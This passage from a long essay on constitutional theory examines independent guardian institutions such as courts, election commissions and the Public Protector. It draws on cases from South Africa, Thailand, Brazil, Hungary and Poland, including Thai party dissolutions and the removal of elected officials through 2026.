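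In *Democratic Legitimacy*, published in English in 2011, Rosanvallon argues that democracies rely on a useful fiction when they treat an electoral majority as the whole people. He argues that an independent authority can represent the whole people in another sense, by preventing any party or interest group from taking over a public power. Its officials must keep demonstrating their impartiality through open procedures and reasoned decisions, because he does not think appointment makes them impartial. They can lose their legitimacy at any time.

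These arguments support giving people on the losing side an impartial body to hear their complaints, but they give less support for letting that body make the final decision. A body that hears objections, publishes its reasons and sends doubtful measures back to parliament already gives citizens much of the editing power Pettit thinks they need. A body also needs a set of rules under which to be impartial between the sides, and neither writer can derive those rules from impartiality alone.

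### Tribe's objection and the limits of fair process

The constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe made a similar argument against Ely in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories*, also published in 1980. Ely wanted judges to police the democratic process without imposing their own values. Tribe answered that nobody can say what a fair process is without relying on values. Whether prisoners or foreign residents should vote, for instance, depends on what it means to belong to a political community.

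Ely's case for judicial protection of minorities is even more open to objection. Almost every law puts some group at a disadvantage. A law against theft burdens pickpockets, just as a law against celebrating Mass would burden Catholics. A judge needs a view about the importance of religious freedom to explain why only the second law shows prejudice.

The problem has become more acute in the United States. *Reconstructing the Law of Democracy* (Charles, Fuentes-Rohwer and Peale 2026) describes a new kind of case in which each party accuses the other of being antidemocratic and effectively asks the Supreme Court to choose between them. The court cannot appeal to the country's shared commitment to democracy, because the parties disagree about what that commitment means.

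Tribe is right that protecting democracy involves substantive values. Gardbaum accepts this and does not defend Ely's sharp line between process and substance. This leaves a more modest defence, that some democratic rules are much less disputed than others and that a guardian has the strongest claim to the final decision where people who dislike the result can check its work.

Counting votes comes closest to that ideal. The parties accept the rules before anyone knows whom they will favour, their agents can watch the count, and a second count should give nearly the same result. Some ballots are hard to judge, as in Florida in 2000, when officials held punched ballot cards up to the light and argued about whether a half-detached scrap of paper was a vote. But doubtful ballots are usually a small share of the total, and observers can see which ones they are.

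A commission that draws districts has more freedom. Anyone with census figures can check that the districts are equal in population, but the commission also has to weigh keeping towns together against giving each party seats in proportion to its votes, and no one can settle that choice with figures.

Campaign rules leave even more room for disagreement. In 2007 South Korea's election commission found that President Roh Moo-hyun had broken a duty of neutrality by attacking opposition politicians, and the Constitutional Court agreed the following January. Tushnet notes that the majority relied on details such as the size of the gatherings and the timing of his remarks, which came within six months of a presidential election. Presidents in the United States openly campaign for their party's candidates, and few Americans think this alone makes an election unfair.

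Banning a party is an extreme use of an unelected guardian's power. In July 2008 six of the 11 judges on Turkey's Constitutional Court found that the governing Justice and Development Party (AKP) had violated the constitution's commitment to secularism. The party survived because a ban required seven votes. It had won nearly 47 per cent of the vote a year earlier, and part of its offence was trying to end a ban on headscarves at universities.

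The AKP's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, later concentrated power in his own hands, but this does not prove the six judges right, because they had not shown in 2008 that he would do so. The dispute that year was mostly about the place of religion in public life, on which Turks deeply and reasonably disagreed. A ban would have removed the party chosen by almost half the electorate, and no recount or second measurement could have shown those voters that the judges were right.

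Tushnet mentions a suggestion that courts in Germany and Israel have been careful to exclude only parties with few supporters. This limits the harm to voters, but it also makes the power to ban parties less useful, since a ban does the least harm when a party is too small to threaten democracy. Banning a party big enough to be dangerous shuts out a large part of the people the guardian is meant to protect.

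### The Nkandla affair

Thuli Madonsela had a much clearer rule to apply in her report as Public Protector on Zuma's country home at Nkandla, which was that officials may not use public money for their private benefit. By March 2014, when the report came out, the cost of what the government called security upgrades had reached an estimated 246 million rand. The upgrades included an amphitheatre, a visitors' centre, a cattle enclosure, a chicken run and a swimming pool. She ordered Zuma to repay a reasonable part of the cost of these five items.

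The National Assembly's next step comes close to demonstrating Tushnet's argument. Gardbaum recounts that the ANC majority relied on a report from the minister of police, a member of Zuma's own cabinet, to clear Zuma. If parliament had been the only check, the matter would have ended there.

Opposition parties went to court instead. In March 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously against Zuma and the Assembly, and held that the Public Protector's remedy was legally binding. The Treasury then set his share of the bill at 7.8 million rand, about 3 per cent of the estimated total, and he paid.

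The court went further in later cases, which also involved other scandals. In June 2017 it ruled that the Speaker could hold a no-confidence vote by secret ballot but declined to order her to. She chose a secret ballot, and Zuma survived by 198 votes to 177, with at least 26 members of his own party voting against him. That December a divided court found that the Assembly had failed to make proper rules for impeaching a president. Chief Justice Mogoeng Mogoeng, who had written the unanimous 2016 judgment, dissented and accused his colleagues of interfering in parliament's work.

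Zuma resigned in February 2018, after the ANC had replaced him as leader and pressed him to go. The guardians had established the facts, recovered some money and made it harder for his party to ignore his conduct, but it was elected politicians who pushed him out. Even this limited role depended on journalists who broke the story, opposition parties willing to sue, and a president who obeyed the court when it ruled against him. It also depended on who held Madonsela's office, since the Assembly later removed one of her successors for misconduct.

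### Evidence from many countries

A single case cannot show that guardians usually work, so political scientists have looked for a wider pattern in elections. Their findings depend a good deal on whether they measure an electoral commission's independence in law or in practice.

In their 2008 article *Electoral Governance Matters*, Jonathan Hartlyn, Jennifer McCoy and Thomas Mustillo compared elections in 19 Latin American countries. They found that elections were better where a professional and independent body ran them, even after they controlled for other political and economic differences. Many of these countries had recently experienced dictatorship or fraud, so a trustworthy commission had a lot to improve.

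Sarah Birch's *Electoral Institutions and Popular Confidence in Electoral Processes*, from the same year, is harder to reconcile with this case. Birch used voter surveys from 28 elections to test which institutions were associated with a belief that the election had been fair. Confidence was higher under proportional representation and public funding for parties, but lower where the election authority was formally independent.

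Countries often create independent commissions because voters are already suspicious, so the finding probably does not mean that the commissions cause the suspicion. In Denmark, the interior ministry and local councils run elections, and hardly anyone doubts them. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that a country can gain public trust by writing independence into law.

The largest of these studies, Birch and Carolien van Ham's *Getting Away with Foul Play?* (2017), covers 1,047 national elections in 156 countries between 1990 and 2012. Elections tended to be cleaner where election authorities, courts, the media and civil society were active and independent, and a strong press or judiciary could partly make up for a weak election authority. Nkandla is consistent with this, since no single institution could have secured accountability alone.

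None of this proves that independence causes good elections. A government that intends to cheat will also pressure the commission, so honest elections and independent commissioners may both come from a government's willingness to lose. This research also relies heavily on experts' ratings, and an expert who has just watched a stolen election is unlikely to rate the commission as independent. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that guardians are always futile, but not to estimate how much cleaner a country's next election would be if it created one.

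### Guardians that do harm

Tushnet, a leading theorist of these institutions, presents case studies of anti-corruption investigations, electoral commissions and audit bodies in his 2021 book. He finds that such institutions sometimes fail to protect constitutional democracy and sometimes undermine it.

India's Election Commission shows how success can bring problems. In the 1990s T.N. Seshan, a career civil servant, turned it into a feared enforcer of campaign rules. Tushnet cites the historian David Gilmartin, who connects Seshan's approach to an old belief among educated Indians that they had a special duty to tame the "unruliness" of everyday life. Cleaner campaigns helped voters, but some of the noise and disorder that offended officials was also how poorer people took part in politics. The commission had no special authority to decide how respectable an election should be.

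Brazil's Lava Jato (Car Wash) corruption investigation did more serious damage. The corruption was real, and according to Issacharoff, more than a third of the national legislature was under indictment by 2017. That July, a judge, Sérgio Moro, convicted former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was leading the polls for the 2018 election. After an appeals court upheld the conviction, the electoral court barred Lula from running because the law disqualifies candidates with such convictions. Jair Bolsonaro won the election and made Moro his justice minister.

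In 2021 the Supreme Court annulled Lula's convictions and found that Moro had been biased against him. The electoral court had applied a clear rule to a court record instead of judging the candidate for itself, as cautious critics of guardians recommend. But the record was unsound, and Bolsonaro had been president for more than two years when the Supreme Court corrected it.

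## Thailand's Constitutional Court and Election Commission against elected governments

No institution in Thailand can overturn a ruling of the Constitutional Court, whereas Brazil's Supreme Court could eventually correct the error against Lula. Since 2007 the Thai court, and a tribunal that briefly replaced it, have removed five prime ministers and dissolved three parties that had come first in a general election. The Election Commission started the cases against those parties. Thailand is the hardest case for defenders of guarantor institutions to explain, because the court and the commission have constitutional protection and do not answer to ministers, which is roughly what those defenders recommend.

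### Who appoints the judges and commissioners

Until 1997 the Interior Ministry ran Thai elections, and candidates commonly bought votes. The constitution adopted that year gave the job to a new Election Commission and created a Constitutional Court, an anti-corruption commission and several other bodies to watch over politicians. A directly elected Senate, whose members could not belong to a party, approved appointments to these bodies.

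Alderman (2023), in *Autocratic Electoral Management*, thinks the reform was also unofficially meant to protect the "traditional elite" of monarchy, army and senior civil servants from elected politicians, by filling the new bodies with loyalists whom politicians could not control.

Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecoms billionaire who became prime minister in 2001, soon evaded this protection. The anti-corruption commission had found that he concealed assets, but the Constitutional Court cleared him by eight votes to seven. He then replaced members of the oversight bodies with loyalists, Alderman writes, and the elected Senate did not stop him.

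The army overthrew Thaksin in September 2006, and constitutions drafted under military rule in 2007 and 2017 changed who made the appointments. The 2007 text gave judges a dominant role in choosing candidates and made almost half the Senate's seats appointed. Under the 2017 text, the junta that took power in a 2014 coup chose all 250 senators for a five-year term. Since 2024 the Senate has had 200 members, whom Senate candidates in 20 occupational groups elect from among themselves without a public vote. Both constitutions also made it easier to disqualify politicians and dissolve parties.

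Senators approve both the court's judges and the election commissioners. According to Kyoto Review's *How the Constitutional Court Erodes Electoral Integrity in Thailand*, the panel that selects some of the judges includes the House speaker and the opposition leader, but also the heads of two senior courts and representatives of other independent bodies. As of October 2024, senators appointed by the junta had confirmed every judge on the court.

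### Parties dissolved and prime ministers removed

| Date | Party dissolved or prime minister removed | Ground given |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2007 | Thai Rak Thai (Thaksin's party) | Paid small parties to stand in the 2006 election |
| 9 September 2008 | Samak Sundaravej | Took fees for presenting a television cooking show, despite a ban on outside employment |
| 2 December 2008 | People's Power Party and two coalition partners; Somchai Wongsawat | Electoral fraud by party executives; Somchai lost office as one of the banned executives |
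| 7 May 2014 | Yingluck Shinawatra | Transferred a senior security official to benefit a relative |
| 7 March 2019 | Thai Raksa Chart | Nominated the king's elder sister for prime minister |
| 21 February 2020 | Future Forward | Accepted a 191-million-baht loan from its leader, which the court treated as an illegal donation |
| 7 August 2024 | Move Forward | Campaigned to amend the law against insulting the monarchy |
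| 14 August 2024 | Srettha Thavisin | Appointed a minister who had been to prison |
| 29 August 2025 | Paetongtarn Shinawatra | Breached ethical standards in a phone call with Cambodia's former leader |

All five prime ministers came from parties aligned with Thaksin. Somchai was his brother-in-law, Yingluck his sister and Paetongtarn his daughter.

Some of the charges concerned serious misconduct. The main opposition parties boycotted the April 2006 election, and an unopposed candidate needed the votes of 20 per cent of registered voters to win, so Thai Rak Thai had a reason to pay small parties to stand. But the makers of the 2006 coup had replaced the court with a tribunal of their own. That tribunal dissolved the party and banned 111 of its executives from politics for five years, under a rule the coup-makers had issued after the offence.

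Samak's case shows that a fairly precise rule can also produce a strange result. The constitution barred a prime minister from being anyone's employee. The judges consulted a dictionary to decide that "employee" covered Samak, who received fees for cooking on television, and all nine voted to remove him.

The court also annulled two general elections called by governments aligned with Thaksin. In 2006 it objected that the 37-day campaign was unfair to other parties and that the position of the voting booths let people see how others voted. Kyoto Review notes that nobody had shown widespread manipulation. In 2014 protesters stopped candidates from registering in 28 districts. The court annulled the whole election because voting had not taken place everywhere on the same day, which gave the protesters the result they wanted. The army seized power later in both years.

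The court has been more lenient towards Thaksin's opponents. In 2010 it dismissed a case to dissolve the Democrat Party, his main rival, because the Election Commission had filed it too late. Prayuth Chan-o-cha, the general who led the 2014 coup, had governed since that year, but in 2022 the court ruled six to three that the eight-year limit on prime ministers applied to him only from 2017, when the new constitution took effect. Each ruling has a legal argument behind it, but together they make it hard to believe that the court applies one standard to both sides.

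### The 2019 election and the missing safeguards

Birch and van Ham compared national elections and found that an independent judiciary, press or civil society could partly make up for a weak election authority. Alderman looked for this effect in Thailand's March 2019 election, the first since the 2014 coup, and did not find it.

After the vote, the Election Commission chose a formula for distributing party-list seats that helped the junta's party, Palang Pracharat. The Constitutional Court had refused to interpret the rules in advance because no dispute yet existed, and it later upheld the formula. Palang Pracharat had come second to Pheu Thai, the party aligned with Thaksin, but it formed a government with 18 partners, many of them tiny. The commission also disqualified more than 1,500 overseas ballots that it had failed to deliver in time for counting.

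The press could not compensate because the junta had suspended critical broadcasters. The commission also ran a monitoring room that searched online posts for breaches of electoral law, so several candidates closed their accounts. P-NET, the main network of election monitors, had 600 observers for the whole country and received no money from the commission. It also had political loyalties, having refused to monitor the 2006 and 2014 elections. When protesters called for the commissioners' impeachment, the commissioners sued some of them for defamation.

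Alderman also compares expert ratings of Thai elections on a scale from 0 to 4. The quality of elections rose from 2.04 in 1996, under the Interior Ministry, to a high for the period of 2.44 in 2001, under the new commission. It fell to a low of 1.39 in 2019, after the traditional elite had captured the commission. The commission's rating for independence in practice fell from 2.80 to 1.41 between 2001 and 2019. This pattern suggests that a captured commission can be worse than an openly political ministry, but it is poor evidence that such bodies never help.

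She attributes the failure of the safeguards to political polarisation, an entrenched authoritarian elite and a commission with too much power. The commission could act against the people who were supposed to check it, because it licensed the observers, monitored the media and could ask the court to dissolve any party that complained.

### The dissolution of Move Forward

Section 112 of Thailand's criminal code punishes anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, queen, heir or regent with three to 15 years in prison for each offence. In 2021, 44 MPs from Move Forward, the successor to Future Forward, submitted a bill that would have reduced the penalties and let only the royal household bring complaints. The party campaigned on the proposal in the May 2023 election and won 151 of the 500 seats, more than any other party, with 38 per cent of the party-list vote. It could not form a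 government because senators appointed by the junta still voted on the prime minister, and most refused to support its leader, Pita Limjaroenrat.

On 31 January 2024 the court ruled unanimously that the campaign was an attempt to overthrow the system of government. It reasoned that the monarchy and the nation were inseparable, so weakening the monarchy's protection endangered national security. The court also said the party had drawn the king into political conflict by asking for votes on the issue. Party members had posted bail for people charged under the law, which the judges treated as further evidence of the party's intentions.

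The Election Commission then asked the court to dissolve the party. On 7 August all nine judges agreed, relying largely on their own January findings, and banned 11 executives, including Pita, from politics for ten years.

Move Forward tried to amend section 112 by submitting a bill to parliament and asking voters to support it. A defender of the ruling can point out that Thailand is constitutionally a monarchy and that the January judgment left parliament free to amend the section through a proper legislative process, but it is hard to think of a more proper process than the one the party used. Waldron expects reasonable people to disagree on questions like how severely to punish an insult to a king. The court settled that question against Move Forward and also punished the party for raising it.

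Kyoto Review reports that Pheu Thai also campaigned on amending section 112 before it formed a coalition with conservative and military-aligned parties. The court rejected a petition against Pheu Thai because it did not believe the party meant to overthrow the regime.

Move Forward's dissolution left most of its MPs in parliament. Thai law gives MPs 60 days to find a new party, and 143 of them soon joined the new People's Party. Future Forward had won 81 seats before it was dissolved, and its successor, Move Forward, won almost twice as many. Dissolution has therefore done little to make the party's ideas less popular, but it has repeatedly removed the leaders voters knew.

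### The removal of Paetongtarn Shinawatra

Paetongtarn's case is the best one for the court's defenders. She became prime minister in August 2024, two days after the court removed Srettha by five votes to four. In June 2025, after a border clash killed a Cambodian soldier, she telephoned Hun Sen, Cambodia's former prime minister and an old friend of her family. She called him "uncle", said a Thai regional army commander was on the opposite side, and offered to arrange whatever he wanted. Hun Sen made a recording of the call public.

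Bhumjaithai, a conservative party with about 70 seats, left her coalition, and 36 senators petitioned the court. On 1 July the judges suspended her by seven votes to two, and on 29 August they removed her by six to three. She had argued that the conversation was private and that she used a friendly tone to prevent fighting. The majority answered that a prime minister who discusses a border dispute with a foreign leader is not acting privately. They found that she had put her personal relationship ahead of the national interest and seriously breached the ethical standards required of ministers.

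Her conduct was much more serious than Samak's hosting of a cooking show, and she had lost most of her support. In a poll by the National Institute of Development Administration (NIDA) that June, only about 9 per cent of respondents chose her as their preferred prime minister. In many democracies she would have faced pressure to resign.

However, the judges made a political judgement that elected politicians could have made. Thailand is a parliamentary system, so the House of Representatives could have dismissed her with a vote of no confidence. Her majority had become very small, and MPs who thought she had betrayed the country could have voted against her and answered to their voters. A president with a fixed term is harder to remove, which gives a court a better reason to take part, as South Korea's did in 2025.

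Her removal also benefited Bhumjaithai. A week later its leader, Anutin Charnvirakul, became prime minister with the votes of the People's Party, which supported him in return for an early election. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *More than 20 Thai senators accused of election fraud* (2026) say that many of the senators chosen in 2024 back Bhumjaithai. A party that had come third in the election therefore gained the premiership after senators sympathetic to it went to court, though this does not show that the judges acted on its behalf.

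### The 2026 election and the barcode ruling

Nearly 38 million people voted in the early election on 8 February 2026. Bhumjaithai won decisively and formed a coalition with more than 290 of the 500 seats, according to Reuters' *Thailand court rejects challenge to ballot secrecy in 2026 election* (2026). Pheu Thai joined the coalition.

Voters soon complained that barcodes and QR codes on the ballot papers could reveal how they had voted. The Ombudsman, another of Thailand's independent bodies, took 22 complaints to the Constitutional Court, as reported in Xinhua's *Thailand's constitutional court to rule on validity of February election ballots* (2026). On 28 September the court upheld the election, ruling unanimously on the QR codes and by eight to one on the barcodes on party-list ballots.

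The majority accepted that someone could trace a party-list ballot to a voter, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). But doing so would require matching the ballot with its stub and the voter list, and the judges thought the storage arrangements made this difficult enough. They told the commission not to use such codes again.

In 2006 the position of the booths had helped to persuade the court to annul an election that Thaksin's party had won. A sceptic will conclude that the court annuls elections over threats to secrecy only when a party it dislikes wins. But the cases differ, because the 2006 ruling also relied on the short campaign and the opposition had boycotted that vote. The 2026 ruling is also more sensible, because 38 million people should not have to vote again when nobody has shown that the secrecy of the ballot was actually breached. Only a similar case against a government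 the court dislikes could show whether the judges have become more restrained.

### Senators, and the commissioners they appointed

The other dispute of September 2026 concerned how the senators had won their seats. Soon after the 2024 Senate election, losing candidates and activists alleged that organisers had paid people to stand and told them whom to vote for. Investigators found networks that paid candidates, arranged their travel and handed out voting charts, according to Xinhua's *Thailand's Election Commission orders legal action against 77 individuals* (2026).

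The reported numbers differ because they refer to different stages of the case:

- The commission's file ran to 75,722 pages and named 427 people.
- A government investigation reportedly implicated 229 people. Commission officials would not confirm this figure. Lohatepanont (2026), in *Where We Stand on the Senate Collusion Case*, counts 138 sitting senators, 13 ministers and 17 Bhumjaithai MPs among the accused, including Anutin, who denied any involvement.
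- One of the commission's own sub-committees favoured dropping the case against all 229, according to the Thai news site Springnews (2026).
- On 14 September the commission decided to send 77 people to the Supreme Court. They were 26 senators, 36 unsuccessful candidates and 15 others.

Posttoday's *มติกกต.ส่งศาลฎีกาคดีฮั้วเลือกสว. 77 ราย ไม่พบโยงภูมิใจไทย* (2026) reports that the commission said it had found no link to Bhumjaithai. *Bhumjaithai Avoids Court in Senate Collusion Case* (Lohatepanont 2026) also reports that the party escaped entirely. But *Gangsters escape* (2026), a post on Political Prisoners in Thailand, a blog hostile to the government, names a serving Bhumjaithai MP and a party clerk among the 77 people whose cases the commission sent to the Supreme Court. All three report that the party's leaders will not face trial in this case.

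The Senate approves election commissioners, and the current Senate had approved four of the seven who decided the case. All four joined the five-to-two majority, while both dissenters had been approved by the earlier Senate, which the junta picked. With only seven votes, this split proves little, since two dissenters picked at random would both come from the three older appointees one time in seven. Still, no commissioner should have to decide whether to prosecute the people who gave them the job, and the public cannot tell whether these four decided honestly.

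The Supreme Court is partly outside this loop because senators do not approve its judges. In September it accepted a case against two senators from Amnat Charoen province, a pork seller and a noodle seller accused of standing in the wrong occupational group (Political Prisoners in Thailand, *Senate rigging*, 2026). The commission had already rejected that complaint.

In November the commissioners voted, again by five to two, to ask the Constitutional Court to define the limits of the Supreme Court's power. Springnews' *กกต. ยื่นศาล รธน. ตีความขอบเขตอำนาจศาลฎีกา สกัดรื้อคดีฮั้ว สว* (2026) reported a fear that the case could reopen the commission's earlier decisions one after another. The commission argued that the Supreme Court cannot begin a fraud inquiry on its own initiative, according to Bangkokbiznews (2026). That argument may have some merit, but the commission was asking the Constitutional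 Court, whose judges need the Senate's approval, to restrain the Supreme Court, whose judges do not.

### What the court's defenders say

Even some critics of the court think people exaggerate its ambitions. Alderman describes its judges as reactive and often reluctant to enter politics. They wait for petitions, many of them from people whom Thais call "serial petitioners". The judges also disagree with one another and sometimes rule for the other side. In January 2024 they cleared Pita of illegally owning shares in a media company, the charge over which Future Forward's leader had lost his seat.

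The court has also dealt with real abuses by Thai politicians. In 2013 Yingluck's party tried to amend the constitution to make the Senate fully elected. The court blocked the amendment after seeing video of an MP voting with several colleagues' cards. Even a supporter of an elected Senate could want someone to stop MPs from casting other people's votes.

The defenders' best argument is that whatever replaced these bodies could be controlled by the government. In 2021 more than 100,000 citizens backed a proposal to abolish the Senate, dismiss the sitting judges and commissioners, and give the House of Representatives a larger role in choosing their successors. Parliament rejected it. Opponents warned that whoever controlled the House would then control every check on the government, and Thaksin's record made this a reasonable fear. If Thailand abolished the Election Commission without replacing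 it, elections would presumably go back to the Interior Ministry, which a Bhumjaithai-led government now controls.

This is a good reason to keep an independent body that runs elections and a court that can review statutes, but a much weaker reason to keep every power the two institutions have. Even if the court could no longer dissolve parties or judge a prime minister's character, prosecutors could still charge politicians with crimes and parliament could still dismiss the government.

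### Which features caused the damage

Vague ethical standards explain only some of the Constitutional Court's removals of Thai prime ministers. Under the 2017 constitution, a minister must have evident integrity and must not seriously breach a code of ethics. The court helped write that code, interprets it and applies it to the government, and the same code governs the judges' own removal. This gave the judges an easy way to dismiss Srettha and Paetongtarn. But the court removed Samak, Somchai and Yingluck before the code existed, so repealing it would still leave the court other ways to remove a prime minister.

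Party dissolution has probably done more harm, because it punishes voters and candidates for the acts of a few leaders. In 2008 the court banned 109 executives of three parties, most of them never accused of fraud. It could have disqualified the offenders and ordered new votes in the affected districts. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommends dissolution only for parties that use or advocate violence to overthrow the democratic order. None of the cases in the table rested on such a finding. Germany's Constitutional Court went further in 2017, when it refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party, whose aims it found unconstitutional, because it thought the party too weak to achieve them.

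Critics also blame the fact that people whom voters did not choose make the appointments. They do under the present system, but an elected Senate failed to protect the bodies from Thaksin. Whether one camp can make the appointments alone seems to matter more. A rule requiring support from both the government and the main opposition party would have obstructed Thaksin, the junta and Bhumjaithai, although it could also have left posts empty for years.

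Nobody can appeal against a ruling of Thailand's Constitutional Court, but the same is true of the constitutional courts in Germany and South Africa. In those countries, however, elected politicians can amend the constitution if they object strongly enough to a ruling. A Thai amendment needs the votes of at least a third of the senators, who also approve the court's judges. The senators can therefore block any change to the judges' powers or how they are appointed.

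These features reinforce one another. A vague standard does less harm if the worst penalty is a reprimand, and even a severe penalty is tolerable when judges trusted by both sides apply a narrow rule.

### What is particular to Thailand

Few other armies have replaced their country's constitution so often after losing patience with elected governments. In most democracies, a party that captured the Election Commission would have to fear its rivals' turn in power, but Thailand's traditional elite could rewrite the rules instead. The monarchy also influenced the commission, which accepted the princess's nomination in 2019 and asked for Thai Raksa Chart's dissolution only after the king publicly objected. Different appointment rules would not have made it easy for the commissioners to ignore him.

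A defender might therefore say that we can learn about military rule from Thailand, but little about guarantors. On Alderman's reading, the court and the commission were never really meant to secure free elections, and they have been rather effective at protecting the traditional elite. If so, they resemble Iran's Council of Guardians, which Khaitan counts as a genuine guarantor of a rule that most democrats reject.

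That defence is too convenient. Alderman finds that about 80 per cent of the countries she classes as autocracies have formally independent election authorities, so Thailand is not unusual in having bodies that are independent only on paper. The 1997 constitution also looked well designed, and reformers had good reason to welcome it, because it protected specialist bodies from ministers and had an elected Senate approve their members. The same protection later made it very hard for voters to regain control of these bodies once their opponents had taken over the appointments.

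## Appointees who outlast the government that chose them

Thailand's traditional elite kept control of independent bodies through the Senate. A governing party can keep some influence more simply by filling independent posts before it leaves office. The American Federalists did this after losing the election of 1800. Their outgoing Congress created 16 judgeships, and President John Adams filled them in his last weeks in office. His successor, Thomas Jefferson, complained that the Federalists had "retired into the judiciary". Jefferson's party abolished the new posts in 1802, but it could not remove Chief Justice John Marshall, whom Adams had also appointed after his defeat. Marshall served until 1835.

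Critics of independent bodies emphasise that Marshall's long career gave a defeated party an ally in high office, while defenders emphasise that it also gave the country a court willing to strike down statutes.

### Insurance theory

The insurance theory, which Hirschl considers too narrow, comes from Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). A party that may lose the next election can tolerate an independent court while it governs, because if it loses, it can challenge the winner there.

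Suppose an independent body blocks some of a party's plans when it governs, a loss of 2 points per term, but spares it a loss of 6 points in each term it spends in opposition. If the party's chance of losing the election is p, its expected gain from the body is 6p − 2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 25 per cent. A dominant party with a 10 per cent chance of losing would therefore reject the body, while a party with a 50 per cent chance would accept it.

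If two parties negotiate and both think they may lose, neither will accept a body that the other controls. They can agree only on one that both expect to be fair, so selfish politicians may produce an impartial institution. But a party that makes the appointments alone does better to choose allies, who won't obstruct it while it governs and will protect it afterwards at least as well as an impartial body would. The theory therefore predicts impartial bodies when rivals of similar strength bargain, and loyal ones when a single party fills the posts and fears defeat.

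Ginsburg and Rosalind Dixon later distinguished three kinds of insurance, which protect a party's chance to return to power, its policies, and politicians personally, for instance from prosecution. Democracy needs the first kind. Insuring policies comes close to what Hirschl calls hegemonic preservation, and insuring politicians personally may protect criminals.

The table lists five officials who were still in office when opponents of the party that chose them won an election.

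| Office | Holder and year chosen | Normal term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| President of Hungary | Tamás Sulyok, 2024 | 5 years | A constitutional amendment ended his term in 2026 |
| President of Hungary's Constitutional Court | Péter Polt, 2025 | 12 years | The same amendment forced him out through a new retirement age |
| Prosecutor general of Hungary | Gábor Bálint Nagy, 2025 | 9 years | Resigned in July 2026 |
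| President of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal | Bogdan Święczkowski, 2022 (as a judge) | 9 years (as a judge) | Newer judges suspended him in October 2026, and he disputes their authority |
| Attorney general of Guatemala | Consuelo Porras, 2018 and 2022 | 4 years | Served until her second term ended in May 2026 |

### Hungary

Hungary's parliament elects constitutional judges, the prosecutor general and the council that regulates the media by a two-thirds vote. This usually forces a government to bargain with the opposition. But Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, held two-thirds of the seats for most of its 16 years in power, so it could fill these posts alone. A later government with a smaller majority would be unable to do so, and a prosecutor general whose term had ended could stay on until parliament agreed on a replacement.

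Fidesz also restarted some terms shortly before it lost. Polt had more than three years left as prosecutor general when he moved to the Constitutional Court in 2025. His move let the party elect him to a 12-year term on the court and his successor, Nagy, to a nine-year term as prosecutor general.

These protections could not stop an opponent with its own two-thirds majority. Péter Magyar's new centre-right party, Tisza, won 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats on 12 April 2026 (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). Fidesz had won 68 per cent of the seats with the same share of the vote in 2022, under electoral rules that it wrote itself and that heavily reward the winner. If Tisza had won 60 per cent of the seats, a landslide in most countries, Orbán's appointees could have stayed for years.

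Magyar called them Orbán's "puppets", as Il Post's *Il primo ministro ungherese contro le «marionette di Orbán»* (2026) reported, and pressed them to leave. Sulyok and Polt refused. Although the constitution already provided for impeaching a president, on 22 June the government published an amendment that would end Sulyok's term and make constitutional judges retire at 70, Polt's age. It gave the public five days to comment. In *Hungary* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepted that Magyar had a mandate to reverse the stacking of institutions, but criticised the haste and the lack of due process.

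However, the Constitutional Court, led by Polt, would have conducted the impeachment, so Magyar had a good reason to avoid a procedure that his opponents' appointees controlled. That reason does not explain why the public had only five days to respond. One source of pressure was that Hungary was about to lose some frozen European Union funds unless it met the conditions for their release, as Jaraczewski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*.

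The retirement age had an awkward precedent in 2011, when Fidesz lowered the age for all judges to 62 to force out senior ones. The EU's Court of Justice found the change unlawful the following year. Human Rights Watch adds that Fidesz lifted the age limit in 2013 so that five constitutional judges it favoured could stay.

The amendment also limits members of parliament to 12 years in total and applies the limit to candidates at the next general election. Fidesz has many long-serving members, while Tisza has few because it is new. This limit is harder to defend as a repair. Removing a defeated party's appointees may restore fair competition, but excluding its experienced candidates restricts whom voters can choose.

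Nagy resigned in July, citing political pressure (Özen 2026, *Magyar'dan ilk adım*). In October Fidesz complained to a visiting Venice Commission delegation that the amendment had cut short the terms of Sulyok and five constitutional judges (Gondola 2026, *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát*). The commission expects to adopt its opinion on 11 or 12 December (Sereg 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*). The opinion will be only advisory, and Eörsi (2026, *Sulyok a Velencei Bizottságnál is rossz helyen keresi vélt igazát*) notes that Fidesz ignored such opinions when it governed.

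### Poland

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023 without the votes to amend the constitution or override a presidential veto. The nationalist Law and Justice party (PiS) had chosen all 15 judges of the Constitutional Tribunal. Three of them held seats that an earlier parliament had lawfully filled in 2015. Andrzej Duda, then president, had refused to swear in the judges that parliament had elected, and PiS had put its own choices in their place.

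The government first took over public broadcasting, which had openly favoured PiS. By law, a National Media Council dominated by PiS appointees chose the broadcasters' managers. On 19 December the culture minister bypassed the council and used the state's rights as a shareholder to dismiss the managers. After Duda vetoed funding for the broadcasters, the minister put them into liquidation. He could cite a 2016 ruling in which the Tribunal found parts of the law on appointments unconstitutional, but that ruling did not transfer the power of appointment to a minister. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that had often criticised PiS, doubted that the takeover was legal.

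In March 2024 the Sejm, the lower house, passed a resolution declaring that the three disputed judges were not members of the Tribunal. The government then stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings in the official journal. The government's supporters argued that a court with improperly chosen members could not issue valid judgments. Critics replied that the constitution makes the Tribunal's rulings final and requires their publication, and that a resolution of one house cannot change this.

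The conflict moved inside the Tribunal in 2026, when the governing majority began electing judges to vacant seats. New judges take an oath to the president, which Jaraczewski's *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (2026) calls largely ceremonial. President Karol Nawrocki, who is close to PiS, treated accepting it as a choice. He accepted Sławomir Patyra's oath on 28 July, according to Do Rzeczy's *Karol Nawrocki przyjął ślubowanie od kolejnego sędziego TK* (2026), but refused others. When he invited only three of the new judges to his palace, the new judges called this an "arbitrary attempt" to select judges, as Gazeta.pl's *Nowi sędziowie TK wydali oświadczenie. Skrytykowali działania Nawrockiego* reported.

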